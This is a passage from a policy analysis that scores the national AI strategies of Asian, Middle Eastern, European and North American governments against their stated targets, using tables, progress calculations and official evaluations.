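Governments can move deadlines without announcing a failure. If Norland's government published an update in 2024 that aimed for the top five by 2030, a scorer who read only the update would find nothing to mark as missed. The original target therefore keeps its date, and the new one is listed as a separate claim. A target reached late keeps the verdict it received at the deadline, with a note of when the country reached it. Lawrence and colleagues, by contrast, counted some late work as implemented, including a report on cloud computing published about 16 months late.

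The definition of an industry can easily change after a government sets a target for it. "AI industry" can mean companies that sell AI software, or include every maker of phones, cars and robots with some AI inside, which gives a much larger figure. The scorer should record the definition with the target and use it to measure both the starting value and the result. If the strategy gives no definition and no official statistics existed at the time, the target cannot be scored.

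The last error is to score only the countries that published targets. Pelissari and colleagues examined 12 strategies and found that five relied systematically on indicators: those of Argentina, Canada, Germany, Mexico and South Korea. A study limited to such documents would leave out the United States and China. Fatima and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their data, which include only countries with a plan.

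Sudria, the larger hypothetical country, has many AI chips, but such a study would also leave it out because its short paper contains no targets. The data should include Sudria with an ambition code of 1 and every country that had no strategy with a code of 0.

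## How the strategies of Asia and the Middle East turned out

China, Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia all published AI strategies between 2017 and 2020. Some of their deadlines have passed and others fall in 2030 or 2031. For a deadline still ahead, a country counts as on course if its percentage progress towards the target at least matches the percentage of time elapsed. Otherwise, it is marked "behind" in the table. For example, South Korea's goals run from 2019 to 2030, so it needs to be about 64% of the way to its targets by 2026 to count as on course.

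| Country | Claim | Deadline | Outcome so far | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Core AI industry above 150 billion yuan | 2020 | Plan gave no definition or starting value | Cannot be scored |
| China | Core AI industry above 400 billion yuan | 2025 | Above 1.2 trillion yuan, by the industry minister's figure | Met |
| China | Core AI industry above 1 trillion yuan | 2030 | Above 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, by the same figure | Reached early |
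| China | The world's primary AI innovation centre | 2030 | 30 notable models in 2025, against 50 from the United States | Behind |
| Japan | 250,000 people a year able to apply AI | 2025 | Certified courses with room for 250,000 a year | Met for places; cannot be scored for people |
| Japan | Basic AI skills for all students, about 500,000 a year | 2025 | Room for 550,000, but in only 51% of institutions | Partly met |
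| Japan | 2,000 AI experts a year | 2025 | Certification scheme does not cover experts | Cannot be scored |
| South Korea | Third in the world in digital competitiveness | 2030 | 10th in 2026, as in 2019 | Behind |
| South Korea | Economic effect of up to 455 trillion won | 2030 | Nobody can observe the effect directly | Cannot be scored |
| India | A provider of AI for emerging economies | None | Large AI sector, no test in the paper | Cannot be scored |
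| Singapore | A leader in AI solutions for key sectors | 2030 | 64.3% of working-age people use AI | On course, on a loose test |
| United Arab Emirates | One of the leading AI nations | 2031 | First in the world for AI use, few models | On course for use, behind for models |
| Saudi Arabia | Among the top fifteen countries in AI | 2030 | 22nd in a 2025 digital ranking | Unclear: depends on the ranking |
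| Saudi Arabia | About $20 billion of investment | 2030 | Very large pledges since 2025 | On course if pledges count |
| Saudi Arabia | 20,000 specialists | 2030 | Depends on who counts as a specialist | Too early to score |

Four of the seven governments have an ambition code of 3. China's State Council wanted the country to become "the world's primary AI innovation center", and South Korea's government wanted its country to be a world leader in AI. The Emirati and Saudi governments also aimed to be among the leading AI nations overall, although a place in the top fifteen is a modest version of that claim. Japan, Singapore and India have a code of 2. Japan's government aimed only to have the best AI workforce for its population and to use AI in industries such as medicine, farming and manufacturing. Singapore's government limited its claim to chosen sectors, and India's offered to serve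 emerging economies.

### China

China's State Council released its AI plan in July 2017. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the plan aimed for the core AI industry to exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. The related industries that AI would stimulate were to exceed 1 trillion, 5 trillion and 10 trillion yuan by the same years.

The plan gave no starting value for the core industry. Caixin Global's *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017) cited an estimate of 15.2 billion yuan for 2017 from the consultancy iiMedia Research. On that estimate, the 2020 target required tenfold growth in three years. Caixin's headline dates world leadership to 2025, but the State Council's date for becoming the world's main AI centre was 2030.

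In March 2026 Li Lecheng, the minister for industry and information technology, put the core AI industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about $174 billion) in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). Measured from the iiMedia estimate, progress towards the 2025 target is:

(1,200 − 15.2) / (400 − 15.2) ≈ 3.1

Other official sources give a different year for the same figure. According to a report on the Chinese Academy of Engineering's website (2026), the core industry passed 1.2 trillion yuan only in 2026, after growing nearly 30%, which implies about 920 billion for 2025. Progress is then 2.4 for the 2025 target and 0.92 for the 2030 target, so China still easily beat the first target and is years ahead on the second.

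The plan does not define the "core" industry, which is a bigger concern than the year. A modest change in what counts as "core" could have decided whether the 2020 target was met, so that target cannot be scored. The 2025 target can be, because the margin is so wide. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, also estimates the industry at over 1.2 trillion yuan for 2025, up 40% in a year, according to Xinhua's *China's AI industry tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025, up 40 pct* (2026). Its definition covers infrastructure, models and applications, with applications making up 55% of the total. Excluding all applications would leave about 540 billion yuan, which is still above the target.

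Nobody can check the targets for related industries in the same way, because almost any factory or hospital that uses AI could count as part of those industries.

China's goal of becoming the world's main innovation centre by 2030 has no specific measure, but the country is second to the United States in both notable models and AI compute. Part of the reason is its weakness in high-end chips, which the State Council listed in 2017 and which US export controls have since made harder to fix.

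The officials who drafted the plan predicted the industry's growth much better than which companies and technologies would lead it. South Korea's government noted in a survey of rival strategies that China had designated Baidu to lead on self-driving cars, Alibaba on smart cities, Tencent on medicine and iFLYTEK on speech. Alibaba did become a leading developer, but of language models. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, two of the best-known Chinese developers today, were founded in 2023. The plan left room for such newcomers, since one of its basic principles was that companies should choose the technology. The generative AI boom also expanded the industry in countries whose governments had set no target for it, so the fact that China met its target is weak evidence that the plan caused the growth.

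### Japan

Japan's 2017 strategy had no comparable target. It named four areas for public and private investment (productivity, health care, mobility and information security) and came with a roadmap for bringing AI into industry. Two years later the government judged that the country had fallen behind, mainly because of companies in the United States and China. Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council's *AI Strategy 2019* (2019), the document that followed, concentrated on education and set yearly numbers for 2025:

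- about 500,000 students, meaning everyone at university or technical college, with basic skills in mathematics, data science and AI
- about 250,000 people able to apply those skills in their own field
- about 2,000 experts, including 100 of the top class

According to a footnote in the strategy, officials reached the 250,000 figure by taking the 160,000 students in each year group who study science, engineering, agriculture or medicine and adding about 30% of the 370,000 in the humanities and social sciences. Nearly two-thirds of the target could therefore come from students who would have learned a good deal of mathematics anyway.

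When Prime Minister Shinzo Abe announced the plan, critics called it unrealistic because Japan had too few teachers, as The Japan Times (2019) reported. On paper they were wrong, because by August 2025 a government certification scheme had approved 366 university courses at the applied level, with room for about 250,000 students a year, according to the economy ministry's summary, *数理・データサイエンス・AI教育プログラム認定制度* (2025). The 592 courses at the basic level had room for about 550,000.

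These figures count the students who could take a course, but the strategy promised 250,000 people with the skills. A university can offer a certified course to a whole year group without most of them enrolling. The target has been met if course places count, but there is no figure for judging it as originally worded.

The evidence on what students learned is mixed at best. The education ministry's national survey received about 130,000 student responses between October 2024 and March 2025. 客観日本's *データサイエンスの遅れ大学も 文部科学省「全国学生調査」結果* (2025) reports that 47% felt they had gained little or no knowledge of mathematics, statistics or data science at university, while 89% felt they had gained knowledge of their own subject. Students are imperfect judges of their own skills, and the survey took place before the last round of certification. Even so, the 47% figure fits poorly with a basic-skills target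 that was supposed to cover every student.

The figures for institutions are consistent with this. 今川 (2026), an education ministry official, reports in the presentation *大学等における数理・データサイエンス・AI教育の推進について* that 51.4% of universities and colleges had a certified course at the basic level and 21.7% at the applied level. The basic-level target was for all students, so places for 550,000 students at half of the institutions meet it only in part. The scheme certifies only basic and applied courses, so it provides no basis for judging the target of 2,000 experts.

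The education ministry kept certifying courses after the deadline. In August 2026 it approved another 47 at the basic level, 46 of them new, and 40 at the applied level, according to MEXT's *令和８年度「数理・データサイエンス・ＡＩ教育プログラム認定制度」の認定・選定結果をお知らせします* (2026).

Japan got this far on its training target because it was an input target. The ministry controls university subsidies and could reward universities for adding courses, but it had much less control over what employers did with the graduates. In the 2025 digital ranking by IMD, a Swiss business school, Japan came 30th of 69 economies overall, down from 23rd in 2019. It came 65th for digital and technological skills and 67th for companies' use of big data. The council also warned in the 2019 strategy that its wider economic aim of matching the labour productivity of the United States, Germany and France within about ten years would require sustained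 nominal productivity growth of more than 6% a year. It gave that figure as a reference and did not set it as a target.

The government has since started again with a new AI law. According to Japan's Cabinet Office, the cabinet adopted the country's first AI Basic Plan under that law in December 2025, and officials drafted a revision in 2026.

### South Korea

The South Korean government's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is the easiest of the seven to score, because most of its 2030 goals have a starting value and a source. South Korea aimed to rise from 10th to third in IMD's digital ranking, from 26th to the top five for its regulatory environment, and from 15th to the top three for cyber security. It also aimed to raise its AI technology from 82% to 95% of the US level, as measured by a state technology institute. Other goals were only loosely linked to AI, such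 as rising from 30th to the top ten in quality of life.

In November 2026 South Korea came 10th of 70 in IMD's ranking, according to The Korea Herald's *S. Korea ranks 10th place in global AI, digital competitiveness* (2026). Progress towards third place is therefore:

(10 − 10) / (10 − 3) = 0

A steady climb would have put the country between fifth and sixth by now.

The comparison is less exact than it appears because IMD has changed the ranking, which is now published as the *World Digital and AI Ranking 2026* (2026). Thailand Business News' *Thailand Ranks 43rd in Global Digital and AI Ranking as Governance Lags* (2026) calls it newly overhauled. The Korea Herald reported that South Korea had risen eight places, the United States had climbed from fourth to first, and Canada had lost the top spot. But in the 2025 ranking as IMD published it, which 今川 reproduces, Switzerland was first,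 the United States second, Canada seventh and South Korea 15th. IMD seems to have recalculated the 2025 places with its new method, which moved South Korea from 15th to 18th without any change in the country.

Judging South Korea's progress in 2030 will require either a 2019 rank calculated with the new method or a 2030 rank calculated with the old one. Without either, the fairest reading is that South Korea has stayed near where it began. The science ministry credited the latest rise to government policy, but the rise is poor evidence for that claim because changing the method moves the country's rank by three places.

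South Korea's difficulty may lie in governance. It placed 27th in that part of the IMD ranking, but third in efficiency and third in technology and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *South Korea Climbs to 10th in 2026 IMD World Digital and AI* (2026). It was also first for research spending as a share of GDP. IMD's governance category differs from the regulatory measure that officials used in 2019, when the country was 26th, but the 27th place gives no sign of a move towards the top five.

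The promised economic effect of up to 455 trillion won, about $390 billion at the time, came from the consultancy McKinsey and a South Korean research institute. It cannot be checked because nobody can observe what the economy of 2030 would have been without AI, and because "up to" makes any smaller result consistent with the claim.

Later South Korean governments kept the number three in the goal but changed almost everything else about it. The Korea–EU Research Centre's *Science Ministry unveils W1.32tr plan on AI technology* reports that under President Yoon Suk-yeol the science ministry aimed to make the country third in digital competitiveness by 2027. Digital Watch's *South Korea sets ambition to become AI leader* describes a newer strategy, which aims for a place among the top three AI powers by 2028. The government will find it much easier to declare success on the newest goal, since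 it depends on what "AI power" means. South Korea is already third by Stanford HAI's count of notable models.

South Korea did well in AI but made no measurable progress on the goal its government chose. The 2019 measures explain little of that success. To support AI developers, the government planned to give 800 organisations between 10 and 40 teraflops of computing power each in 2020. Even if all had received the maximum, the total of 32,000 teraflops would have equalled fewer than a thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips. Established companies such as LG had far greater resources. State support for computing has since grown. *한국, 미국·중국·영국 등 6개국과 'AI 준비도' 최상위 평가* (박, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Boston Consulting Group moved South Korea and Japan into the top group of its AI maturity ranking for the first time, and links South Korea's rise to large public investment in computing and home-grown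 models.

### India and Singapore

India's 2018 strategy was a discussion paper from NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank. It proposed research centres and named five sectors where AI could help most: health care, agriculture, education, smart cities and transport. It also presented India as a place to develop AI solutions for other emerging economies. None of these proposals had both a deadline and a test of success, so their outcomes can't be scored.

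Funding came almost six years after the paper, in March 2024, when the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, worth about ₹104 billion over five years. By then India already ranked high on measures that use totals. A country of 1.4 billion people with a large software industry will do well on many totals whatever strategy its government publishes. But India has no entry in Stanford HAI's 2025 count of notable models by country, a measure on which population helps less than capital.

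Singapore began in 2017 with AI Singapore, a research and training programme with up to S$150 million over five years. Its national strategy, published in 2019, aimed to make the country a leader by 2030 in developing and deploying AI in sectors that matter to its citizens and businesses. The strategy chose five national projects, in freight, municipal services, chronic disease, education and border control. The government could build these itself because it runs most of the services concerned.

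Singapore's leadership claim came with no test, so "on course" is a judgement. It rests on the country's high adoption rate and on the IMD ranking, where Singapore was third in 2025 and second in 2026. Both measure the use of technology, which was the strategy's focus. Singapore was already rich, well connected and highly educated in 2017, so a structural forecast would also have put it near the top. This makes it a poor case for judging whether strategy or structure is the better predictor. In December 2023 the government replaced the strategy with a new one that aims for 15,000 AI practitioners.

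### Saudi Arabia

The Saudi strategy, the latest of the seven, dates from October 2020. Besides its goals for investment, specialists and start-ups, the government aimed to make Saudi Arabia one of the top fifteen countries in AI by 2030.

Saudi Arabia's rank depends on the index. It was 22nd in IMD's 2025 list, which measured digital competitiveness as a whole, and outside the top ten in Stanford's vibrancy index for 2023. Some AI rankings award points for having a strategy, so anyone scoring the country's progress should choose one that does not and use it until 2030.

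Of Saudi Arabia's goals, the $20 billion investment target looks the most likely to be met. In May 2025 the country's sovereign wealth fund launched Humain, an AI company. Within days, Humain announced joint plans worth up to $10 billion with the chip designer AMD and more than $5 billion with Amazon's cloud business. Together these come to about three-quarters of the target, but the spending would be spread over several years and could be much lower than announced.

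In 2020, Saudi Arabia's investment target of $20 billion over a decade was bold for a country with few AI companies. Private investors put more than fourteen times that amount into US AI start-ups in 2025 alone. Saudi Arabia could therefore meet its target in full and still become less important relative to the leaders.

Oil revenue explains both Saudi Arabia's goal and its progress. The government can direct capital into AI faster than most, but specialists take years to train, and the country started with a small research base. The target of 20,000 specialists is therefore a better test of the strategy's effect than the amount invested. Anyone assessing that target in 2030 will need to know how many of the specialists completed a degree and how many a short course.

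### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates is the hardest case for structural forecasts. It has only about ten million people, yet it leads the world in AI adoption and has hosted some of the most ambitious AI projects outside the United States and China. If a national strategy has ever lifted a country above the position its economic structure predicts, the effect should be visible there.

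The United Arab Emirates announced its AI strategy in October 2017 and appointed the world's first minister for AI the same month. The strategy aimed to improve public services, make the country first in AI investment across several sectors, and create a valuable new market. A fuller version later set the goal of becoming a leading AI nation by 2031. In 2019 Abu Dhabi announced a graduate university devoted to AI. All of this happened before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so the strategy was not a reaction to the boom that followed.

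But the country's capital, energy and small population were also visible in 2017. Its sovereign wealth funds were among the largest in the world. It had abundant gas and was building four nuclear reactors at Barakah. Its people were mostly of working age, well connected and, on average, rich. The table compares what a careful forecaster could have inferred from those facts with what happened.

| Outcome | What structure suggested in 2017 | What happened |
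|---|---|---|
| AI adoption | High, as in other rich and well-connected countries | 73.3% in the second quarter of 2026, first in the world |
| AI compute | Possible, with money and power but no chip industry | Plans announced in May 2025 for a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi |
| Notable models | Few, because the research workforce was small | The Falcon models of 2023, then no entry in Stanford HAI's 2025 count |

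Structural factors predicted the right direction in all three cases, but would not have predicted that the Emirates would rank first in adoption. In 2017 it was outside the world's top ten by income per person, behind Norway, Switzerland and the United States.

Like the Emirates, Qatar has a small population, a great deal of gas and a large sovereign fund, and its income per person is higher. Yet Microsoft estimates that about 38% of working-age people in Qatar used AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 64% in the Emirates. Capital, energy and population size cannot explain this gap, because the two countries are so alike on all three.

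The UAE's AI strategy does not necessarily explain the gap. Qatar published one too, in 2019, so merely having a strategy is not the difference. Emirati policy may have done more than Qatar's to put AI into schools and government offices. Dubai also has a large business-services sector whose office work suits AI tools, and its expatriate professionals might have adopted them without any encouragement. With only two countries, no method can separate these explanations.

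Structural factors better predict how the Emirates fared in building AI models. The Technology Innovation Institute, a state-funded research centre in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon in 2023, and its largest versions were among the strongest openly available models of the time. A year later, the Emirates dropped out of the top five in Stanford's index. The government could afford the chips and staff for one strong family of models, but larger countries had many teams, and the Emirates had few researchers to replace those who left. A forecast based on the size of the workforce would have predicted roughly this result.

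The Abu Dhabi campus is the largest remaining uncertainty. Capital and energy made the Emirates an obvious site, and if developers complete the campus, the country will have a much larger share of the world's AI compute. However, the chips need US export licences, a condition that a forecaster in 2017 could not have foreseen from data on national characteristics or from the Emirati strategy.

The Emirati strategy also had structural causes. The government had large reserves and an economy that depended on oil, which gave it the means and the motive to bet on a new technology. Saudi Arabia's government made the same bet three years later. If wealth from oil and gas leads governments to write ambitious strategies and also pays for what follows, the ambition code adds little to a forecast that already includes that wealth. The strategy could then explain only the Emirates' early start and very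 high rate of use.

### Israel and Malaysia

Two countries gained weight in AI without a national strategy from those years, and both get an ambition code of 0.

Israel's government came close to adopting a national AI strategy. A team under Isaac Ben-Israel and Eviatar Matania, two veterans of its cyber policy, drew up proposals for a national AI programme. The country then held four elections between April 2019 and March 2021, and parliament passed no state budget until November 2021. Companies kept investing despite the political delay. Intel bought the AI chip designer Habana Labs for about $2 billion in December 2019, and in April 2020 Nvidia completed its $7 billion purchase of Mellanox, whose networking equipment connects the chips in large AI data centres. According to Stanford HAI, private AI investment in Israel was about $1.5 billion in 2023, more than in South Korea, India, Singapore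 or Japan.

A structural forecast would have predicted Israel's AI trajectory. The country had many engineers and very high research spending for its size, and decades of experience selling technology companies to American buyers. Those sales also limit the government's control over the chip and networking businesses, which now answer to owners in California.

Malaysia's government launched its AI roadmap for 2021–2025 only in 2022, and an earlier decision in Singapore mattered more. In 2019, Singapore paused new data centres because of the electricity and land they used. Developers looked for sites nearby, and the Malaysian state of Johor had land, power and a short fibre connection to Singapore. Microsoft and Google each announced investments of about $2 billion in Malaysia in May 2024. Malaysia's growing share of AI compute is therefore large if measured by where the data centres are,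 but small if measured by who owns them.

A forecaster in 2019 would have needed to consider Malaysia's spare capacity together with its neighbour's shortage, and a ranking that scores each country separately does not capture that relationship. Malaysia did not yet have an AI strategy for the forecaster to use.

Israel and Malaysia do not show that strategies are useless, because they are included here for having succeeded, and most countries without a strategy gained no weight. A code of 0 also does not mean that a government did nothing. Israel had a public agency that funded technology companies, and Malaysia had offered tax breaks to digital businesses since the 1990s. A forecaster who codes only documents with "AI" in the title will miss both.

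## How the strategies of North America, Europe and Russia turned out

Official evaluators or auditors have examined the strategies of Canada, France and the European Union in detail, so there is better evidence for their scores than for most of the Asian scores. The evidence for the United Kingdom, Germany, Finland, the United States and Russia is thinner.

France, Germany, the United Kingdom, the United States and Russia have an ambition code of 3 because their governments all claimed a place among the world's leaders in AI. Finland has a 2 because its government claimed to lead only in applying AI. Canada also has a 2, since the *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, from its innovation department ISED, describes the 2017 aim as leadership in AI research. The EU has no code because its member states are counted separately.

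| Country | Claim | Deadline | Outcome so far | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 85 research chairs | March 2021 | 105 | Met |
| Canada | Second place in Stanford's AI index | 2023–24 | Third, by the government's count | Missed |
| France | €1.5 billion of state money | 2022 | About €1.27 billion committed | Partly met |
| France | €128 million for university courses in AI | 2022 | Nothing committed | Missed |
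| Germany | 100 additional AI professorships | 2025 | All filled, by the ministry's count | Met |
| Germany | €3 billion of federal money, later €5 billion | 2025 | Figures available for one ministry only | Cannot be scored |
| Germany | A leading centre for AI | None | No entry in the 2025 count of notable models | Cannot be scored |
| United Kingdom | 1,000 state-funded AI doctoral students at a time | 2025 | Training centres planned for about 1,000 | Met for places |
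| United Kingdom | Research spending of 2.4% of GDP | 2027 | About 2.9% for 2020, after a change of method | Cannot be scored |
| EU | €20 billion of public and private investment | 2020 | €31–37 billion, or under €13 billion for research alone | Depends on the definition |
| EU | €20 billion a year | Every year after 2020, later "by 2030" | €12.7–16 billion in 2020 | Missed for 2020; cannot be scored for 2030 |
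| EU | €2 billion from EU programmes | 2022 | About €1.4 billion | Partly met |
| Finland | Basic AI course for 1% of the population | None | More than 1% enrolled | Reached for enrolments |
| Finland | World leader in applying AI | None | Second in the EU for use by businesses | Cannot be scored |
| United States | Continued leadership in AI | None | First in models, compute and investment | Held so far |
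| Russia | Leading positions in AI | 2030 | No entry in the 2025 count of notable models | Behind |

### Canada

The Canadian government gave CIFAR C$125 million for 2017–2022 to support three institutes (Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto) and to hire or keep leading researchers. About 69% of the money was for research chairs, which are five-year grants that a researcher can spend on students, equipment and a higher salary.

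The Canadian government's first evaluation, by ISED (2022), counted 105 chairs in March 2021, against a target of 85. The number of students and postdoctoral researchers working under members of the institutes nearly tripled in three years, from 504 to 1,431. However, some targets were too low to be a useful test. CIFAR had aimed for five international policy consultations by March 2023, but its chairs had already reported 118 by March 2021.

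Spending was slower than hiring. By March 2021, four years into the five-year plan, the government had paid CIFAR about C$66 million for the strategy, or 53% of the total.

ISED acknowledged several limits to its evaluation. It could not isolate the effect of the federal money because other governments and companies also funded the institutes. Many interviewees ran the programme or received money from it. The performance data came from researchers' own reports, in which the evaluators found double counting and implausibly high values. The evaluators had planned to survey trainees but had contact details for only one small group.

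The evaluation offers some evidence that the chairs kept people in Canada. Of 52 chairholders who answered a survey, 39 had considered a similar job abroad. But 50 of the 105 chairs went to researchers who were already there, and nobody knows how many would have left without the grant.

In 2021 the government expanded the strategy with C$443.8 million over ten years, much of it to help companies use and sell AI. The second evaluation, ISED's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025), again shows officials and institutes meeting their input targets:

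- The chairs supervised 310 graduates in 2023–24, against a target of 160.
- The institutes had 360 active research teams, against a target of 150.
- There were 129 chairs, close to the target of 135 for March 2026.

Computing power was the main exception. The government set aside C$40 million for it in 2021, but most steps ran one to two years late because of slow procurement, scarce equipment and disagreements about who should get the chips. By then large language models had raised demand so much that the 2024 budget included C$2 billion for AI computing, fifty times the original sum.

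Canada had 10% of the world's top 0.5% of AI researchers in 2019, second only to the United States, but by 2022 its share had fallen to 3% and its rank to sixth. In 2024, 4.7% of Canadian companies had adopted AI, which put the country 28th in the OECD. The *Submission to the Consultation on Canada's Renewed AI Strategy* by the Dais, a Canadian policy institute, concludes that research leadership has not led to broad gains in innovation or productivity.

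The government also set two ranking targets for the second phase. It met the easier one, staying in the top four of the G7 in the Global AI Index published by the British company Tortoise, but missed the other, second place in Stanford's index. ISED reports third place in Stanford's index for both 2022–23 and 2023–24. This is hard to reconcile with Stanford's own 2023 ranking, which put Canada outside the top ten. Counting only the G7 doesn't explain the difference, since five other G7 countries were in the top ten and Canada would be sixth at best. ISED may have used an older version of the index or a different part of it. Canada missed the target either way, but it is unclear by how much without knowing which edition ISED used.

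The evaluation does suggest that the funding led to additional projects. Among companies that received money for AI projects, 38% said they would not have gone ahead without it, and most of the others said they would have done less or started later. These answers come from recipients, who have a reason to praise the programme. Even if they are accurate, they don't show that the funding improved Canada's rank. Other countries were also spending, and the C$25 million a year in the first phase was about 0.001% of Canadian GDP.

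ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) has sections on Canadian-controlled computing and on helping Canadian AI companies grow, two areas that the 2017 plan left out.

### Germany

In November 2018 the German government promised €3 billion for AI by 2025, and in 2020 it raised this to €5 billion. It also promised at least 100 additional professorships and wanted "AI made in Germany" to become a mark of quality known around the world.

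The professorships are the clearest success. By the research ministry's count, universities have filled all 100. The number is easy to check, but it is a poor measure of how much research capacity Germany gained. A professor who moves from one German university to another fills a new post without adding a researcher to the country, and the vacancy left behind may take years to fill. Since 2022 the federal and state governments have also permanently funded a group of AI research centres, which are likely to outlast the strategy.

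It is harder to judge whether the German government kept its promise to spend €5 billion in 2019–2025, or about €700 million a year. In a 2024 answer to members of parliament, published by the Bundestag, the government put the research ministry's AI budget at more than €1.6 billion for the legislative term that began in 2021. The ministry spent about €280 million on AI-specific measures in 2022. Other ministries had a share of the €5 billion, so the research ministry's figures are not enough to tell whether the government kept its promise. A full account would also have to separate new money from research grants that the government would have paid anyway.

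Germany did not gain the position its government wanted. It has no entry in Stanford HAI's count of notable models for 2025. In 2024 Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg company that many politicians had seen as Germany's answer to OpenAI, stopped competing on large general models and turned to services for companies and public bodies. Stanford's overall index ranked Germany eighth for 2023. An earlier version, which ISED reproduced, ranked it seventh for 2021, but the method changed in between.

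The professorships may still have been worthwhile, since professors train students and publish research, and the benefits can take ten years or more to appear. But frontier models also need large amounts of capital and computing power, which a university post doesn't provide.

One private data centre in Germany would cost more than twice as much as the whole federal AI strategy. The Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl, is building it at Lübbenau in Brandenburg for about €11 billion. Hightech Agenda Deutschland (2026), the government's current technology programme, lists the project, which is due to open in stages by the end of 2027 with up to 100,000 AI chips.

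The new programme is easier to evaluate than the 2018 strategy because Hightech Agenda Deutschland's *HTAD Roadmap 1.0 Künstliche Intelligenz* gives each milestone a year, an indicator and a list of those responsible. One milestone is at least 100 examples of transferring AI research into practice by 2028. Like the 100 professorships, this is an input target, so Germany could reach it without catching up with other countries.

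### France

President Emmanuel Macron announced in March 2018 that the state would spend €1.5 billion on AI by 2022. The Cour des comptes found that the government had committed about €1,272 million of the €1,527 million it had planned, or 83%. The money also went to different purposes from those first planned.

| Purpose | Planned (€ million) | Committed (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | 445 | 588 |
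| Defence and security | 410 | 366 |
| Public services and data | 154 | 204 |
| Business | 390 | 114 |
| University courses below doctoral level | 128 | 0 |
| Total | 1,527 | 1,272 |

Research received about a third more than planned, while business received less than a third of its planned share and university courses received nothing. France therefore "partly met" its spending target overall, but business and university courses would count as large failures if each purpose were scored separately.

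Even the total is uncertain. The auditors warned that ministries had struggled to reconstruct their spending, mainly because they had relabelled parts of existing programmes as AI money. *Une IA à la française* (2024), by the French think tank Institut Choiseul, puts spending in the same phase at €1.8 billion. The French government's *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025) reports more than €2.5 billion invested since 2018. On the auditors' figures, the state had committed about €1.3 billion in the first phase and used about €0.4 billion in the second by June 2025, or about €1.7 billion in total. The difference probably comes from counting budgets as spending and from including general research programmes.

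The auditors could not measure private spending at all. Governments had announced several totals, none based on a sound method. Officials had also gradually stopped collecting indicators of how much of the plan they had carried out. By 2025, about a third of Villani's 2018 recommendations were still largely undone.

The results the auditors could confirm were mostly in research. Four new institutes brought together 150 chairs and more than 500 researchers. A national supercomputer, Jean Zay, opened in 2019 at 16 petaflops (16 quadrillion operations per second) and reached 37 by 2022, though the fastest US machine already ran at 200 in 2019. Researchers used Jean Zay to build BLOOM, a language model that the auditors judged similar in performance to OpenAI's GPT-3. The auditors also thought France had missed the chance to turn BLOOM into a product like ChatGPT, because no group of companies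 with enough money took it over.

France nevertheless rose from 13th to fifth in the Global AI Index between September 2024 and September 2025, and to third for research and training. It had more than 1,000 AI start-ups in 2025, twice as many as in 2021.

Some of that success had other causes. The founders of Mistral AI, France's best-known AI developer, came from the French offices of Google DeepMind and Meta in 2023. Meta had opened its Paris research lab in 2015, three years before the strategy. Both companies came for the mathematicians and engineers French universities were already training. The strategy's investments in research chairs and computing may have helped keep them in France, but the Cour des comptes did not estimate how many would have left otherwise.

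### The European Union

The EU's coordinated plan of December 2018 aimed for public and private investment in AI to reach €20 billion in total for 2018–2020 and €20 billion a year after that (European Commission, 2018). The Commission later moved the deadline for the annual target, and its online notice *New OECD-EC Report* describes the aim as €20 billion a year by 2030.

The best evidence on the first target comes from the Commission's own research service. Evas, Sipinen and colleagues (2022), in *AI Watch*, took national statistics on research, software, equipment, wages and training and multiplied each category by its estimated AI-related share, based partly on patents and scientific publications. They estimated a total of €12.7–16 billion for 2020, about 67% of it private.

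Their growth rates imply totals of about €7.4–8.3 billion for 2018 and €10.6–12.5 billion for 2019. This brings the three-year total to €31–37 billion, well above the €20 billion target.

However, when the European Commission announced the plan, it promised the €20 billion for research and innovation. Evas and colleagues also counted items such as technology specialists' wages and university teaching. Research and development made up about €4.8 billion of their higher estimate for 2020 and €3.9 billion for 2019. If the 2018 figure was no higher than the 2019 figure, the three-year total for research was under €13 billion. Innovation is broader than research, so the amount that should count lies between that total and their overall total, and the plan has no rule for calculating it.

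The estimates also change between editions. An earlier edition, the Joint Research Centre's *AI Watch*, put 2019 investment at €7.9–9 billion, at least a quarter below the later figure for the same year. A newer method puts 2023 investment at €220–294 billion, more than ten times the yearly target. Spending can hardly have risen that much in three years, so most of the jump must come from the change of method.

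The European Court of Auditors examined only the money that the Commission itself controlled. Science|Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024) reports that the Commission nearly reached its target of €1.5 billion for 2018–2020 but fell €600 million short of the €2 billion planned for 2021–2022, because the EU's new research programme started late. In its reply, the European Commission (2024) claimed to have mobilised more than €3 billion in those two years. That figure counts money offered in calls for proposals for AI work across the whole research programme and a separate digital programme.

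The auditors found it hard to tell what the money had achieved. The Commission had no systematic way of labelling AI projects until 2020, and it rarely checked whether anyone used the results after a project ended. AI projects led to an average of 0.65 patent applications per €10 million spent, compared with 0.87 for the research programme as a whole. One cybersecurity project for self-driving cars produced a 117-page plan for using its results but no commercial product. The Commission rejected the auditors' call for targets specific to AI research, arguing that the technology changes too fast.

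In the Council of the European Union's *Council Conclusions on the European Court of Auditors' Special Report No 08/2024* (2024), ministers agreed that the 2018 investment targets "can no longer serve as a benchmark". Anyone scoring the strategy should still use them, because few long-range targets would ever be missed if governments could retire them when circumstances change.

The plan's influence on governments is easier to see than its influence on investment. The Commission credits it with the adoption of 23 national strategies, though some came late. The plan also started the work on common rules that led to the EU AI Act. Neither is a good measure of Europe's position in AI. In 2023 venture capital for AI was about €55 billion in the United States, €18 billion in China and €8 billion in the EU.

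### The United Kingdom and Finland

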